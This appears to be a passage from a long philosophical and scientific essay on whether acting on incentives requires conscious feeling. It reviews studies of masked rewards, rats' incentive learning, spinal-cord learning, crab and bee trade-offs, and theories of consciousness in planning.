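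Some researchers think that only some fear reactions require awareness. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* reports that the warning affected people's startle even without awareness, but affected their sweating only with it. However, Mertens and Engelhard reviewed the literature and found no sign that other measures gave stronger evidence of learning without awareness than sweating did.

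Newer studies have mixed results. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* describes fear learning from coarse patterns that flickered too fast for people to see. *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, a preregistered study by Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), found that brain responses differed between 50 people who had noticed which words and vibrations came before a loud noise and 31 who had not. *Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* reports that young people classed as unaware still distinguished threat from safety to some extent, but its authors accept that these participants may just have found the connection hard to put into words.

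Even a clear success would be better evidence about warnings than about incentives. In ordinary fear conditioning, people get the shock whatever they do, so it isn't a penalty they can avoid by behaving differently. The fines in the 2008 experiment depended on people's choices, and the volunteers seemed to learn to avoid losses about as well as they learned to win. But this finding was part of the result that later studies failed to reproduce.

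### Rewards without a reported feeling

Other experiments use a reward that people can see, and test whether they have to feel anything for it to affect them. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior and Judgments of Value*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to notice, then offered them a drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after the happy faces than after the angry ones, although they reported the same mood. The faces had no such effect on people who were not thirsty.

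The faces seem to have changed how attractive the drink was. They were not incentives themselves, since nobody could earn a smile by drinking. The drinkers were conscious of the drink and probably of their thirst, and a mood questionnaire could easily miss a slight or brief change in feeling. So the experiment supports the view that people's motivation can change without their noticing a change in mood, but it doesn't show that the drink attracted them without any feeling.

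Drug experiments come closer to a reward that produces no feeling. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes a study in which former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported not feeling them. They did not keep pressing for a placebo, so hope alone is not a good explanation. However, they had long taken opioids that they could feel, and they may have noticed a slight effect that they did not report. The evidence would be stronger if people who had never taken an opioid did the same.

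The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain results like these by separating "wanting" from "liking". They use quotation marks because neither word has to refer to a conscious state. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a sign of one, has on behaviour. "Liking" is the immediate positive reaction to getting it, which researchers can observe in the faces of babies and rats tasting something sweet. "Wanting" can rise or fall without a matching change in "liking". Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food but still react normally to sugar in their mouths. Addicts may seek a drug more and more urgently while enjoying it less.

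This counts against Aumann's inference from wanting something to expecting a pleasant emotion from it. If "wanting" can grow while pleasure shrinks, people are moved by more than expected pleasure. But an addict usually feels a strong craving, so motivation without pleasure can still involve feeling. Aumann could revise his claim to say that people need to feel either craving or pleasure. The morphine study would count against the revised claim only if the former addicts felt neither, and their reports covered the drug's effects, not the urge to press.

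### Rewards in blindsight

Masking leaves people with a faint, brief signal, but someone with blindsight can look at an object for as long as he likes. Humphrey describes a patient known as DB, who correctly guessed the position and shape of objects in the half of his visual field where he said he saw nothing. His success surprised him, and he didn't regard it as his own ability to see.

Blindsight would therefore be a good test of learning from unseen rewards, but most of the evidence comes from animals. Kato and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Instrumental Learning in Blindsight Monkeys*, studied monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys moved their eyes around a screen to find a hidden target area, and when they found it, a visual signal appeared that they had learned to associate with reward. They learned where the area was even when the signal appeared on their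 blind side. But they kept searching after a signal on that side, whereas they stopped after one on the side where they could see. They apparently learned from the unseen signal without realizing that they had found the target.

This is probably the best evidence that a signal of reward can teach a new action without visual experience. It fits Humphrey's account of the monkey Helen, who collected peanuts but seemed to doubt that she could see. But the monkeys could not describe what they saw, so the claim that they had no visual experience rests on a comparison with human patients, some of whom report a vague sense that something has happened on their blind side. Like Helen, the monkeys could presumably taste their rewards.

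### Known incentives and new ones

An unseen picture can probably change how much effort people make for a reward they already understand. Several groups have found this with different tasks, and simple excitement is a less likely explanation because hidden coins mattered more when a task was harder. The main doubt is whether people were really unaware, since a few glimpses of a coin could produce a small average effect. There is much less reason to believe that people can use an unseen cue to choose between two actions. When Skora and colleagues tested this directly, people failed, even though they had learned the right answers a few minutes earlier.

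There is weaker evidence that people can learn a new incentive from unseen cues. A registered replication failed to reproduce the most direct evidence, and stricter experiments found evidence against the claim. There are more studies on fear, but they are not much more convincing. Results from monkeys with blindsight leave open the possibility of such learning and suggest that masking may be a poor way to test for it.

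A counterexample to Aumann's theory would be someone who learned from a reward without ever being aware of it. The 2008 result would not be one even if it had held up, because the volunteers wanted the money and saw every pound they won or lost, and only the symbols were hidden. The coin experiments don't provide one either, because people learn what a pound is worth by consciously earning and spending money. Aumann could attribute the extra squeeze to earlier feelings, as he does with a driver's habits.

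Even if people respond to hidden cues, that would not show that an agent with no experience could do the same, because everyone in these experiments was awake and having many other experiences.

The failures also don't show that such an agent couldn't respond. Besides keeping a symbol out of awareness, a mask cuts short the brain's processing of it, and Skora and colleagues suggest that a masked symbol may never reach the areas that connect an outcome with the choice that caused it. An agent that received the symbol clearly but felt nothing would not have this problem.

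## Must an animal feel an outcome before it can learn its value?

The people in the masking experiments already knew what money was worth, but a laboratory rat has to learn the value of a new food. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, two psychologists who studied how rats do this, concluded that the rat has to feel something in order to learn that value.

### What a rat is pressing for

Their argument builds on the lever test for goal-directed action, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) taught hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food for free. Away from the lever, they then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and the others ill after eating the free food. Rats that became averse to the earned food pressed the lever less than rats that became averse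 to the free food. A general loss of energy or appetite would have slowed both groups, because every rat had been made ill.

The lever must deliver no food during the test. If it still delivered food, a rat acting from habit would press, taste something nasty and press less the next time, so it would soon look just like a goal-directed rat. Without food, an early drop in pressing has to come from the rat combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

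Researchers can also devalue a food without making the rat ill. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, a computational modeling paper, describes rats that learn to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution. After filling up on one of these foods, the rats choose between the levers and mostly press for the other food.

After long training, though, rats keep pressing a lever for a food that has lost its value, as Dickinson and Balleine report in *Hedonics*, their chapter of the book *Pleasures of the Brain*. When Coutureau and Killcross temporarily shut down one area of the frontal cortex in such rats, the rats took the food's value into account again. So the habit seems to override what the rat knows about the outcome without erasing it.

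### Watermelon in Palermo

Dickinson traces the next step to a holiday in Sicily. One hot afternoon he went looking for watermelon, found it in a market square in Palermo, and ate his first slice, which was delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was very sick. A couple of days later, thirsty again, he walked back to the square for more. The sight of the slices made him briefly nauseous, but he remembered how good the watermelon had been and tried a slice. It disgusted him, and he has never knowingly eaten watermelon since.

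Years later he learned that one bout of sickness can produce a lasting aversion to a flavour, even if the nausea comes an hour or more after the taste, and that new flavours are more prone to this than familiar ones. That explained why he had turned against the melon and not the wine, but not why he had walked back to the square. His body must already have acquired the aversion, yet he wanted watermelon as much as before.

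In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar water in a single session, then made them ill with a mild toxin. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed as readily as before. Other rats, also made ill, tasted the sugar water again in a separate cage before returning to the lever, and they hardly pressed. As controls, some rats became ill too late to form an aversion, and some drank plain water in the separate cage. Pressing fell only in rats that had both acquired the aversion and tasted the sugar water again afterwards.

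The 1981 experiment did not need a separate tasting, but it probably included a tasting by accident. It paired the food with illness several times, so the rats tasted the food again after it had first made them ill. A rat that eats a food until it is full also keeps tasting it as its appetite fades.

Hunger has the same delayed effect. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learned to press for food while hungry do not slow down when full until they have eaten that food on a full stomach. *Animal emotion* describes the reverse case. In an experiment published in 1992, Balleine trained well-fed rats to press for a food that was new to them, then made some of them hungry. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others unless they had already eaten the food while hungry. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, because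 the animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in each state of its body.

### A feeling as the go-between

Dickinson and Balleine explain these results by proposing that the rat and Dickinson each have two systems. One consists of reflexes and habits and responds directly to the state of the body. For example, rats normally reject very salty water, but a rat that is short of salt accepts it at the first taste. The other system plans, using representations of each action's outcome and that outcome's value, but it has no direct access to the body's needs. Something therefore has to keep the planning system's values in line with those needs. *Preference vs Aversion*, a set of lecture notes on these experiments, calls this an "interface problem".

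In their solution, the rat learns the sugar water's new value through a feeling. When it tastes the sugar water again, its body reacts and it feels nausea while perceiving the sugar. Together, the nausea and the perception lower the sugar's value in the planning system, which can then use the new value without any feeling. Dickinson says that he still avoids watermelon, though he doesn't know whether it would disgust him now.

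Drug experiments support parts of this account. Balleine and colleagues gave rats ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, when they tasted the sugar water again. These rats later pressed the lever more than rats that had tasted it without the drug, as if the sugar had lost less of its value. Giving the drug only when the rats were back at the lever made no difference, which fits the claim that a stored value needs no further feeling. In another experiment, well-fed rats ate a tasty food under midazolam, a sedative that makes rats react to food as if it tasted better. They later worked harder for that food.

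Dickinson and Balleine's theory is narrower than Aumann's. They believe that habits form without any consciousness, so feeling matters only for goal-directed action, and only when the animal learns the outcome's value, not when it acts. Aumann says much the same about experienced drivers, but he thinks feelings also help to form the habit.

### Contact, reaction or feeling?

When a rat tastes the sugar water again, it has contact with the sugar, a bodily reaction to it and, perhaps, a feeling. The anti-nausea experiment suggests that contact alone is not enough to change the sugar's value, since the drugged rats tasted the sugar too. But the drug would weaken both the reaction and the feeling, so we can't tell from the experiment which one changed the value.

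A planner that feels nothing could produce the same results. Suppose it stores a value V for sugar water and updates it only on tasting some, by the rule V ← V + α(r − V). This rule has the same form as the model-free update, but here V is the value of an outcome, as in the model-based formula, and r signals the body's reaction. Let V be 10 and α be 0.8. After the illness, tasting sugar water would give r = −10, but the planner hasn't tasted any since, so V is still 10 and it presses the lever. One taste lowers V to 10 + 0.8 × (−10 − 10) = −6, and it stops pressing. If a drug reduces the reaction to 0 during the tasting, V falls only to 2, and the planner still presses a little. Giving the drug at the lever has no effect, because the planner's choice there depends on V, not r.

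Dickinson and Balleine accept that evolution could have used an unconscious device of this kind. They compare it to an industrial sensor that turns the pressure in a vessel into a number a computer can use. They claim that nature "as a matter of fact" used conscious experience, through a neural process they call mysterious. This makes feeling necessary only in the weakest of the three senses, as the way animals happened to evolve. It also means that we cannot tell from the rats' behaviour whether the signal is felt, because they would press the same way in either case.

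The case for a felt signal rests partly on how rats react to tastes. They lick and swallow when they taste something sweet and gape at something bitter, and Dickinson and Balleine believe that feelings arise from these reactions. But *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports the same sort of reaction to sweetness in rats without a forebrain and in babies born without most of theirs. The review takes this as a sign that other parts of the brain also contribute to experiencing pleasure. One could equally conclude that the reaction doesn't require a feeling, and some researchers call it "implicit" liking for that reason.

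A later experiment is a more direct problem for the theory. In *Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events* (2009), Wassum, Ostlund, Balleine and colleagues made rats hungrier, which normally makes sugar taste better to them and makes them work harder for it. They then blocked opioid receptors in different parts of the brain. When they blocked receptors in the nucleus accumbens or the ventral pallidum, the rats no longer reacted more favourably to the taste, but they still worked harder for the sugar. When they blocked receptors in the basolateral amygdala, the rats still reacted more favourably but did not work harder. If the value of a goal came from the pleasure that these reactions express, blocking receptors in the accumbens or pallidum should also have stopped the rats from working harder. A defender of the theory could say that the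 reactions are a poor measure of pleasure and that the real feeling depends on the amygdala. That is possible, but the defender could then no longer cite rats' reactions to taste, which were the original evidence for the theory.

In people, pleasure and value usually change together. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* notes that people who have eaten all they want of one food rate its pleasantness at zero and stop working for it, though other foods usually keep their appeal. But these people have also had contact with the food and a bodily reaction to it, so, as with the rats, the test leaves open whether learning the food's new value required the feeling.

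Contact with the outcome may not always be necessary. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on decision-making in the brain, cites a result by Robinson and Berridge that seems to contradict incentive learning. Their rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth, and they shrank away from the lever. The researchers then made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted any salt in that state.

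The two results may concern different systems. Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats approached a signal, whereas Balleine's rats had to work out whether pressing was worthwhile. Still, the salt-deprived rats responded to a new value they had never felt. Their brains presumably combined a memory of the taste with the current state of the body. If the brain can do this for a signal, there is no obvious reason why it could not, in principle, do the same for a goal.

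One detail in Dickinson's anecdote also doesn't quite fit the theory. He felt nauseous at the sight of the melon and took a bite anyway, so a feeling directed at the melon did not immediately end his desire for it, though the nausea may have been too weak. In the version the two men published in 1993, his appetite had already faded when he saw the slices, which fits the theory better.

### Learning below a cut spinal cord

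For habits, there is evidence that value can shape behaviour without being felt. In *Instrumental learning within the spinal cord*, James Grau and colleagues (1998) cut rats' spinal cords high in the back, so that the brain could no longer exchange signals with the hind legs through the cord. They shocked one leg whenever it was extended. Each rat had a yoked control, a partner that received the same shocks at the same times regardless of what its own leg was doing.

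The first group, unlike the yoked controls, held the leg up for longer and longer, which reduced the number of shocks. Since both groups received identical shocks, the difference must come from the link between the shock and the leg's position. The researchers then let every rat avoid shocks by lifting its leg. The first group relearned the response quickly, but the yoked controls failed to learn it, apparently because uncontrollable shocks had impaired the cord's ability to learn. When the researchers delayed the start and end of each shock by a tenth of a second, even rats that could control the shocks did not learn.

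The cord's learning meets the minimum definition of responding to an incentive and reaches the second of the four grades, the learned habit. Past shocks strengthened a response, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the cord represented the shock as an outcome or could have changed the response if the outcome's value had changed. The cord could not learn from a penalty as delayed as a fine that arrives by post three weeks after the offence.

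The rats had intact brains and were presumably conscious, but the learning took place in a part of the nervous system cut off from the brain. People with a completely severed spinal cord report no feeling from below the injury. Someone could reply that the cord itself has a faint experience that it cannot report. No experiment can rule this out, but no independent evidence supports it, and the same reply could protect the theory against any counterexample.

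These results are a serious problem for Aumann's broader claim, because the spinal rats formed a habit and we have no reason to believe that any feeling was involved. The results fit the view of Dickinson and Balleine, who expect habits to form without consciousness.

### Unlimited associative learning

Even if simple learning can happen without experience, perhaps a more complex kind cannot. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed one such kind as a marker of consciousness. They borrow their method from the chemist Tibor Gánti, who listed features that most scientists attribute to life and then looked for one capacity that requires them all. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on endless variations.

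In *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) begin with eight features that most researchers attribute to consciousness. A conscious animal perceives an object as a whole that has parts, for example, and distinguishes what it does from what happens to it. It can also give the same thing a different value in different conditions. The capacity that they think requires all eight is unlimited associative learning, which has four components:

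- The animal can learn about new combinations of features, such as apples that differ in colour, shape and smell.
- It can learn that the same thing is good in one situation, bad in a second and neutral in a third, and can weigh several things against each other.
- It can connect a signal with an outcome even when there is a gap between them.
- It can build on what it has learned, as when a tone comes to predict a light that already predicts food.

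This kind of learning is called "unlimited" because the number of possible combinations is vast, not because the animal can learn anything. Jablonka and Ginsburg find it in every vertebrate tested, in some arthropods, and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They judge from fossil brains that it originated in the Cambrian, about 540 to 485 million years ago. They don't count simpler associative learning as a marker of consciousness, so they can accept that the spinal cord learns without calling it conscious. They also treat the marker as a sign of when consciousness evolved, not of when it begins in an individual. A newborn baby can feel hungry before it can learn in this way.

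The proposal is closely related to incentive learning. Jablonka and Ginsburg, citing Dickinson and Balleine, argue that an animal with all four components represents both what its actions lead to and which outcomes are its goals. If the marker is reliable, every animal that reaches the third grade in this way feels something.

But the marker depends on a view of consciousness that not everyone shares. Jablonka and Ginsburg write that the processes behind their eight features constitute minimal experience, though they admit that some gap remains between any such description and experience itself. They report two opposite objections. Walter Veit and Louis Irwin would call the marker too demanding, because an animal could have simple feelings without such advanced learning. Humphrey would call it too lenient, because intelligent learning might give an animal access to information without any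 sensation. Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, agrees with Ginsburg and Jablonka that learning was central to the evolution of consciousness, and adds that the learning had to involve memory. But he accepts that unconscious mechanisms could in principle bring the same general benefits, a wider range of behaviour and faster changes to it.

The theory is testable. Jablonka and Ginsburg expect masking to prevent unlimited associative learning but leave simpler learning intact, and they expect people with blindsight to be incapable of the unlimited kind with objects in their blind field. The monkeys with blindsight that learned from an unseen signal fit these predictions if their learning counts as simple. The masking experiments are harder to reconcile with the theory, because Skora and colleagues' participants failed to learn even two masked symbols, and learning that simple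 should have survived. Jablonka and Ginsburg could answer that unfamiliar symbols are complex patterns, but then they would need to draw a clear boundary between the two kinds of learning before anyone runs the test.

### Trade-offs in crabs and bees

Weighing one thing against another is part of the second component, and some biologists treat it as a sign of feeling in its own right. Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, gave small electric shocks to hermit crabs inside their shells. Some crabs lived in a kind of shell the species prefers, and others in a kind it likes less. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer of them left the preferred kind. Most crabs stayed, and when Elwood and Appel offered them a new shell, those that had been shocked approached it faster, inspected it for less time and were more likely to move in.

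In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons and colleagues (2022) let bees drink sugar solution from colour-marked feeders that were either unheated or heated to 55 °C. When both kinds offered equally sweet solution, the bees avoided the hot feeders. As the solution in the unheated feeders became weaker, the bees visited the hot ones more. The bees used the colours to choose, so their brains must have been weighing heat against sugar. A change in the sensitivity of their feet or mouthparts would not be enough to explain their choices.

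Both experiments are good evidence against a fixed reflex, which would make a crab leave a good shell as readily as a bad one. They also suggest that these animals compare different kinds of outcomes on something like a common scale. The researchers say only that their results are consistent with pain. Concluding that the animals probably feel pain requires the further premise that an animal without feelings would be unlikely to make such trade-offs.

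That premise is what Aumann and his critics disagree about, and the conclusion is very sensitive to it. Suppose that a biologist starts out 30% confident that hermit crabs feel pain, and thinks that a crab in pain would make the trade-off with a probability of 0.9. Let q be the probability that a crab without feelings would make it too. After seeing the trade-off, her confidence should be

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × q)

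If q is 0.1, her confidence rises to 79%. If q is 0.9, it stays at 30%. Someone who believes that incentives work only through feeling will choose a low q and find the crabs very persuasive. Someone who thinks that an unfelt signal would do as well will choose a high q and learn almost nothing from them. (The same choice determines what to make of similar trade-off tests on language models.)

The biologist cannot then use the crabs to support the belief that made her choose a low q, but she could try to estimate q from other kinds of evidence. People can say what they feel, so researchers could test whether people still make such trade-offs when they report not feeling the penalty. Some patients, for example, notice pain but do not mind it. If people consistently stopped making the trade-offs in such cases, a low q would be more reasonable, at least for animals with similar brains. But the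 researchers would have to make sure that these people still had full information about the penalty, and no experiment with masking has done that.

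## What might consciousness add to planning and comparing options?

A hermit crab in the shock experiments weighs a shock it has just received against the shell it is in. Planning instead deals with outcomes that haven't happened yet. Several theorists think consciousness is useful for this, though they disagree about what it contributes.

Suppose a thirsty zebra can drink from a muddy puddle nearby or from a clean river further away, where a lion is resting. The puddle water is worth 4 to the zebra and the short walk subtracts 1, so the puddle is worth 3 overall. The river water is worth 10 and the longer walk subtracts 2. An attack by the lion would subtract 40 and has a 10% chance of happening, which is an average loss of 4. The river is then worth 10 − 2 − 4 = 4, so the zebra should go there. If the chance of an attack rises above 12.5%, the puddle is better. If all water were worth twice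 as much to the zebra, it should accept a risk of up to 27.5%.

The calculation puts water, effort and danger on a common scale, whether or not valence supplies that scale. It also depends on the zebra having some way to represent a river that is out of sight, let both thirst and fear influence its movements, and detect when a plan has gone wrong.

### Rehearsing an action without moving

The neuroscientist Germund Hesslow, in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, proposes that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. Hesslow (2002), in *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception*, bases the theory on three assumptions:

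1. The brain can start an action in its motor areas but suppress the movement.
2. It can activate its sensory areas from within, much as real sights and sounds do.
3. Both real and simulated actions can evoke a simulated perception of their usual consequences.

The front of the frontal lobes controls only the broadest features of behaviour. Commands become more specific as they pass backward to the primary motor cortex, which controls single muscle contractions. So the brain could begin an action and stop it before any muscle moves.

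The zebra would begin walking to the river in this suppressed way. That would evoke the view along the path, which would prompt the next simulated step, and so on until the river and the lion appeared. The zebra would then do the same for the puddle and choose whichever visit turned out better. The three assumptions don't explain what makes one visit better, but the brain could presumably evaluate an imagined lion with the same systems it uses to evaluate a real one.

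*Human Consciousness*, a review article, describes consciousness as a secure space for trying out actions. The benefit is that people can imagine facing a danger, such as a lion, without getting hurt. The review traces the idea through the psychologist Edward Tolman's "covert trials" and the philosopher Karl Popper's conjectures and refutations.

Masicampo and Baumeister (2013), in *Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions*, also connect conscious thought with events beyond the here and now, but deny that it directly controls behaviour. In their view, the unconscious mind uses conscious thought to combine ideas and reach new conclusions, which influence later actions and help people fit into a complex society.

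Their theory is about people, so a herder is a better example than the zebra. At home in the evening, she remembers the lion, pictures tomorrow's trip to the river, and thinks about how her neighbours would react if she used their puddle. She decides to go to the river with two friends. The next day, unconscious processes largely control her walk there.

*On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action* similarly finds consciousness especially necessary when several outcomes are possible. People can then imagine different futures and work out how their actions might lead to each. But the article finds no evidence that consciousness can produce behaviour by itself, and notes that consciously supervising a well-learned skill can spoil it, as when a performer chokes under pressure. If this is right, consciousness matters more for someone who reads on Friday about a fine that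 starts on Monday than for a driver who brakes out of habit near a speed camera.

### Pausing to look for something better

In *A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2012) thinks that consciousness is mainly for learning, and that animals could often choose faster without it. She suggests that an animal quickly picks a candidate action but holds it back while the cues that prompted it and the action's expected results play out in working memory. The animal then goes ahead unless a better action or explanation turns up. The less certain it is, the longer it waits.

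An animal that pauses may lose out, because another animal may get there first or the situation may change. Suppose the zebra always drinks from the puddle, worth 3, and hasn't noticed that the river is now worth 4. If pausing once loses the zebra 0.2, it is worthwhile for a single visit only if the zebra has more than a 20% chance of discovering the better option. If the zebra could use the discovery on five visits, the chance only needs to be more than 4%.

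Bryson's main evidence comes from a test in which monkeys learn that A beats B, B beats C, and so on, then choose between items such as B and D. Younger monkeys usually take longer when the items are close together in the order. In a study by Rapp and colleagues, old macaques answered faster than younger ones on every part of the test and just as accurately. But when the rewards changed, the old monkeys didn't learn the new ones. Bryson concludes that the younger monkeys spent the extra time searching for better solutions. An old monkey has probably already learned most of what it can from its environment, so it has less to gain from searching.

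On this account, the zebra needs consciousness to notice that an incentive has changed, but not to respond to one it already knows. The driver who always pays the meter never notices such a change. But Bryson says she has yet to show that conscious attention and a feeling of awareness accompany the period of search. The monkeys couldn't report what they felt, and a weaker ability to hold back actions could explain both their speed and their failure to learn.

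### Finding the weak step in a plan

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls thinks an animal such as a zebra can unconsciously weigh its need for water against the risk of a lion. His *A Higher Order Syntactic Thought (HOST) Theory of Consciousness* (2004) describes two routes from rewards to action. People share the older one with monkeys and, to some extent, other mammals. It estimates the reward from each option, subtracts costs such as lost energy and the risk of predators, and selects the option with the highest net reward. Rolls thinks evolution built this calculation into the brain, so the animal doesn't have to think about it.

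The other route is to make a plan with several "if … then" steps for one particular occasion. Suppose the herder expects that if her brother drives some goats along the far bank, the lion will follow them, and she can then fill her water containers. She comes home with the containers empty, but she can't tell from that alone which step went wrong. If she could arrange each of the three steps in four ways, the plan would have 64 versions, and by trial and error she might have to try the other 63. But if she thinks back and realises that the lion ignored the goats, she has to change only that step, which leaves three alternatives.

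Rolls calls this kind of thinking higher-order thought because it consists of thoughts about other thoughts. He proposes that having such thoughts about a plan feels like something, as long as the symbols in the plan refer to real things. On his theory, consciousness accompanies the thinking used to correct plans, so a system that made plans but couldn't think about them would not be conscious, even if it used language well.

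Reasonable evidence supports two routes. Some patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that represents rewards, keep choosing something that is no longer rewarded while saying that they shouldn't. Their conscious knowledge that the incentive has changed doesn't change what they do. Rolls (2011), in *Consciousness, Decision-Making and Neural Computation*, adds that random variation in the firing of nerve cells can influence the brain's choice between the two routes.

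The link to feeling is much weaker. Rolls argues that the herder's plans have to take account of her thirst and fear, and that only a very special machine could use these states in such planning without feeling them. He admits that this step involves some "mystery". *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to language areas. These could carry information about rewards into a plan, but that doesn't show that anyone has to feel those rewards. In *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, Rolls (2020) himself says that the usefulness of the computations is what matters in practice, and that they operate at the computational level, not at the level of subjective experience.

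The theory also has the awkward consequence that if zebras have no higher-order thoughts, they feel no thirst. Rolls leaves open whether other animals have such thoughts. A newborn baby without them would seem to feel no hunger either.

### Several systems and one set of muscles

The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella (2005), in *The Function of Phenomenal States*, explains consciousness by the conflicts between different parts of the brain. His theory has four steps:

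1. The brain contains several systems with different concerns. One works out how to move and handle objects, while others deal with needs such as water, air and avoiding injury.
2. Each system can combine information from several senses unconsciously, but cannot take account of the other systems' concerns.
3. They all try to control the skeletal muscles, which can often carry out only one action at a time.
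4. Conscious states allow the systems to influence one another, so that together they produce a single suitable action.

Someone who runs across hot sand to reach water feels pain even though running is the right thing to do. Morsella takes this as a sign that the system for avoiding injury has no information about the benefits of water. Morsella's theory also explains why people feel themselves chew but not digest, since digestion doesn't compete for the skeletal muscles.

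In *Homing in on consciousness in the nervous system*, Morsella, Godwin and colleagues (2016) apply a later version of the theory to a simplified mammal resting in a warm cave. It smells smoke and leaves, but hesitantly, because the warmth still inclines it to stay. The researchers compare the muscles to one steering wheel with many drivers. The zebra at the river also has conflicting inclinations, to drink and to flee the lion. According to the theory, a zebra without experience might still jump away from the lion or swallow water already in its mouth, but it couldn't approach the river despite the lion.

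Morsella distinguishes these conflicts from ordinary dilemmas, such as choosing between a holiday in Granada and one in Hawaii. Someone who has decided on Granada can forget about Hawaii, but the runner can't stop feeling the pain. The theory therefore applies better to walking up to the river than to comparing it with the puddle beforehand.

Morsella also makes the unusually direct claim that without consciousness it is "impossible to perform an instrumental act for an incentive", such as pressing a lever for food or to avoid a shock. He accepts that a single clear exception would refute the theory, for example if a hidden word such as "endure" made people tolerate cold water for longer.

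Some results look like exceptions to Morsella's theory, such as the extra effort people made for hidden coins (though they could feel the strain) and the spinal rats that learned to avoid shocks. Morsella also expects people with blindsight to be unable to look for food when they are hungry, yet the monkey Helen found her peanuts. He could exclude the animal results because his 2005 article is only about humans. The theory would then depend on human experiments, in which it is hard to be sure that people were unaware.

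Morsella also concedes that an automaton, or a neural network with well-connected parts, could integrate the same information without phenomenal states. He claims that evolution happened to use conscious states for this purpose in humans. On this view, consciousness is necessary only in the weakest of the three senses.

He compares the brain to a computerised slot machine. An ordinary computer follows fixed rules, so it can't generate truly random numbers, but engineers can connect it to a radioactive source that decays at random. Conscious states might similarly do something for the brain that its other processes can't. But while we know that radioactive decay gives the computer randomness, nobody has identified what experience provides that ordinary signals between nerve cells don't.

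### Broadcasting to the whole brain

Global workspace theory gives consciousness a more general role. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene later developed it. In this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel. When one piece of information becomes dominant, it enters a shared "workspace", which broadcasts it to the rest of the brain so that different processes can work on it together.

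Suppose the zebra sees the lion. Once the workspace broadcasts that information, the zebra's memory system can retrieve a memory of an attack last year, its navigation system can search for a route around the lion, and the systems that monitor its body can register how long it can go without water. Without the broadcast, the zebra might startle at the lion but not take a detour.

In support of the theory, researchers have found that brain activity is more widespread when people report seeing something than when they process it unconsciously. Rolls objects that the theory doesn't specify how widespread the activity has to be. Driving uses a lot of the brain, yet people can drive a short distance while thinking about something else. Even talking may not be enough for consciousness. The psychologist Larry Weiskrantz used to ask Rolls how he was each morning, and when Rolls said he was fine,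 Weiskrantz told him he had no right to say so because he hadn't reflected on it.

Morsella and colleagues object instead that theories of this kind don't specify which information needs to be broadcast. The brain combines some information unconsciously. When a ventriloquist speaks, for example, it combines sight and sound, and the voice seems to come from the puppet.

Rolls quotes Dehaene as saying that consciousness "reduces to what the workspace does". If that is right, explaining how the workspace broadcasts information also explains consciousness. If not, the theory explains only access to information, and a system could broadcast information about a lion without feeling anything.

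### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | What consciousness does in the water example | Experience or access? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesslow | Rehearses each trip | Access is enough for planning | People who cannot simulate actions and perceptions plan as well as others |
| Masicampo and Baumeister | Helps the herder think about tomorrow | Access | People handle remote events equally well without conscious thought |
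| Bryson | Gives the zebra time to find a better option | Access | People readily notice changed rewards without conscious attention |
| Rolls | Helps the herder correct a failed plan | Access does the work, and experience accompanies it | Someone corrects new multi-step plans without being aware of thinking about them |
| Morsella | Lets thirst and fear jointly control the legs | Experience, at least in humans | An unconscious cue helps someone endure pain for a reward |
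| Global workspace | Makes the lion's presence known throughout the brain | Access | Information that people cannot report guides many unrelated processes at once |

The theories disagree most clearly about what consciousness does when the lion is in full view. Morsella and colleagues expect it to shape what the zebra does at that moment. Masicampo and Baumeister think conscious thought usually deals with things that are somewhere else, so it would matter more when the herder was planning her trip at home. Rolls thinks the older route can weigh the water against the lion unconsciously, which Morsella says people can't do.

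An experiment could in principle decide between these last two views by testing whether someone unaware of both a reward and a danger can still weigh one against the other when choosing how to move. Success would refute Morsella, but failure would support him less than it might seem to, because the person would probably lack access to the reward and the danger as well as experience of them. This is Block's problem again, and it affects Morsella most because he gives experience itself a function. The other theories can accept that access performs that function.

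### Does simulation explain experience?

Hesslow argues that simulation can explain "the appearance of an inner world". This is plausible as an account of what people imagine. If imagining a river activates the brain's sensory areas in much the same way as seeing one, the imagined river should look something like a real one.

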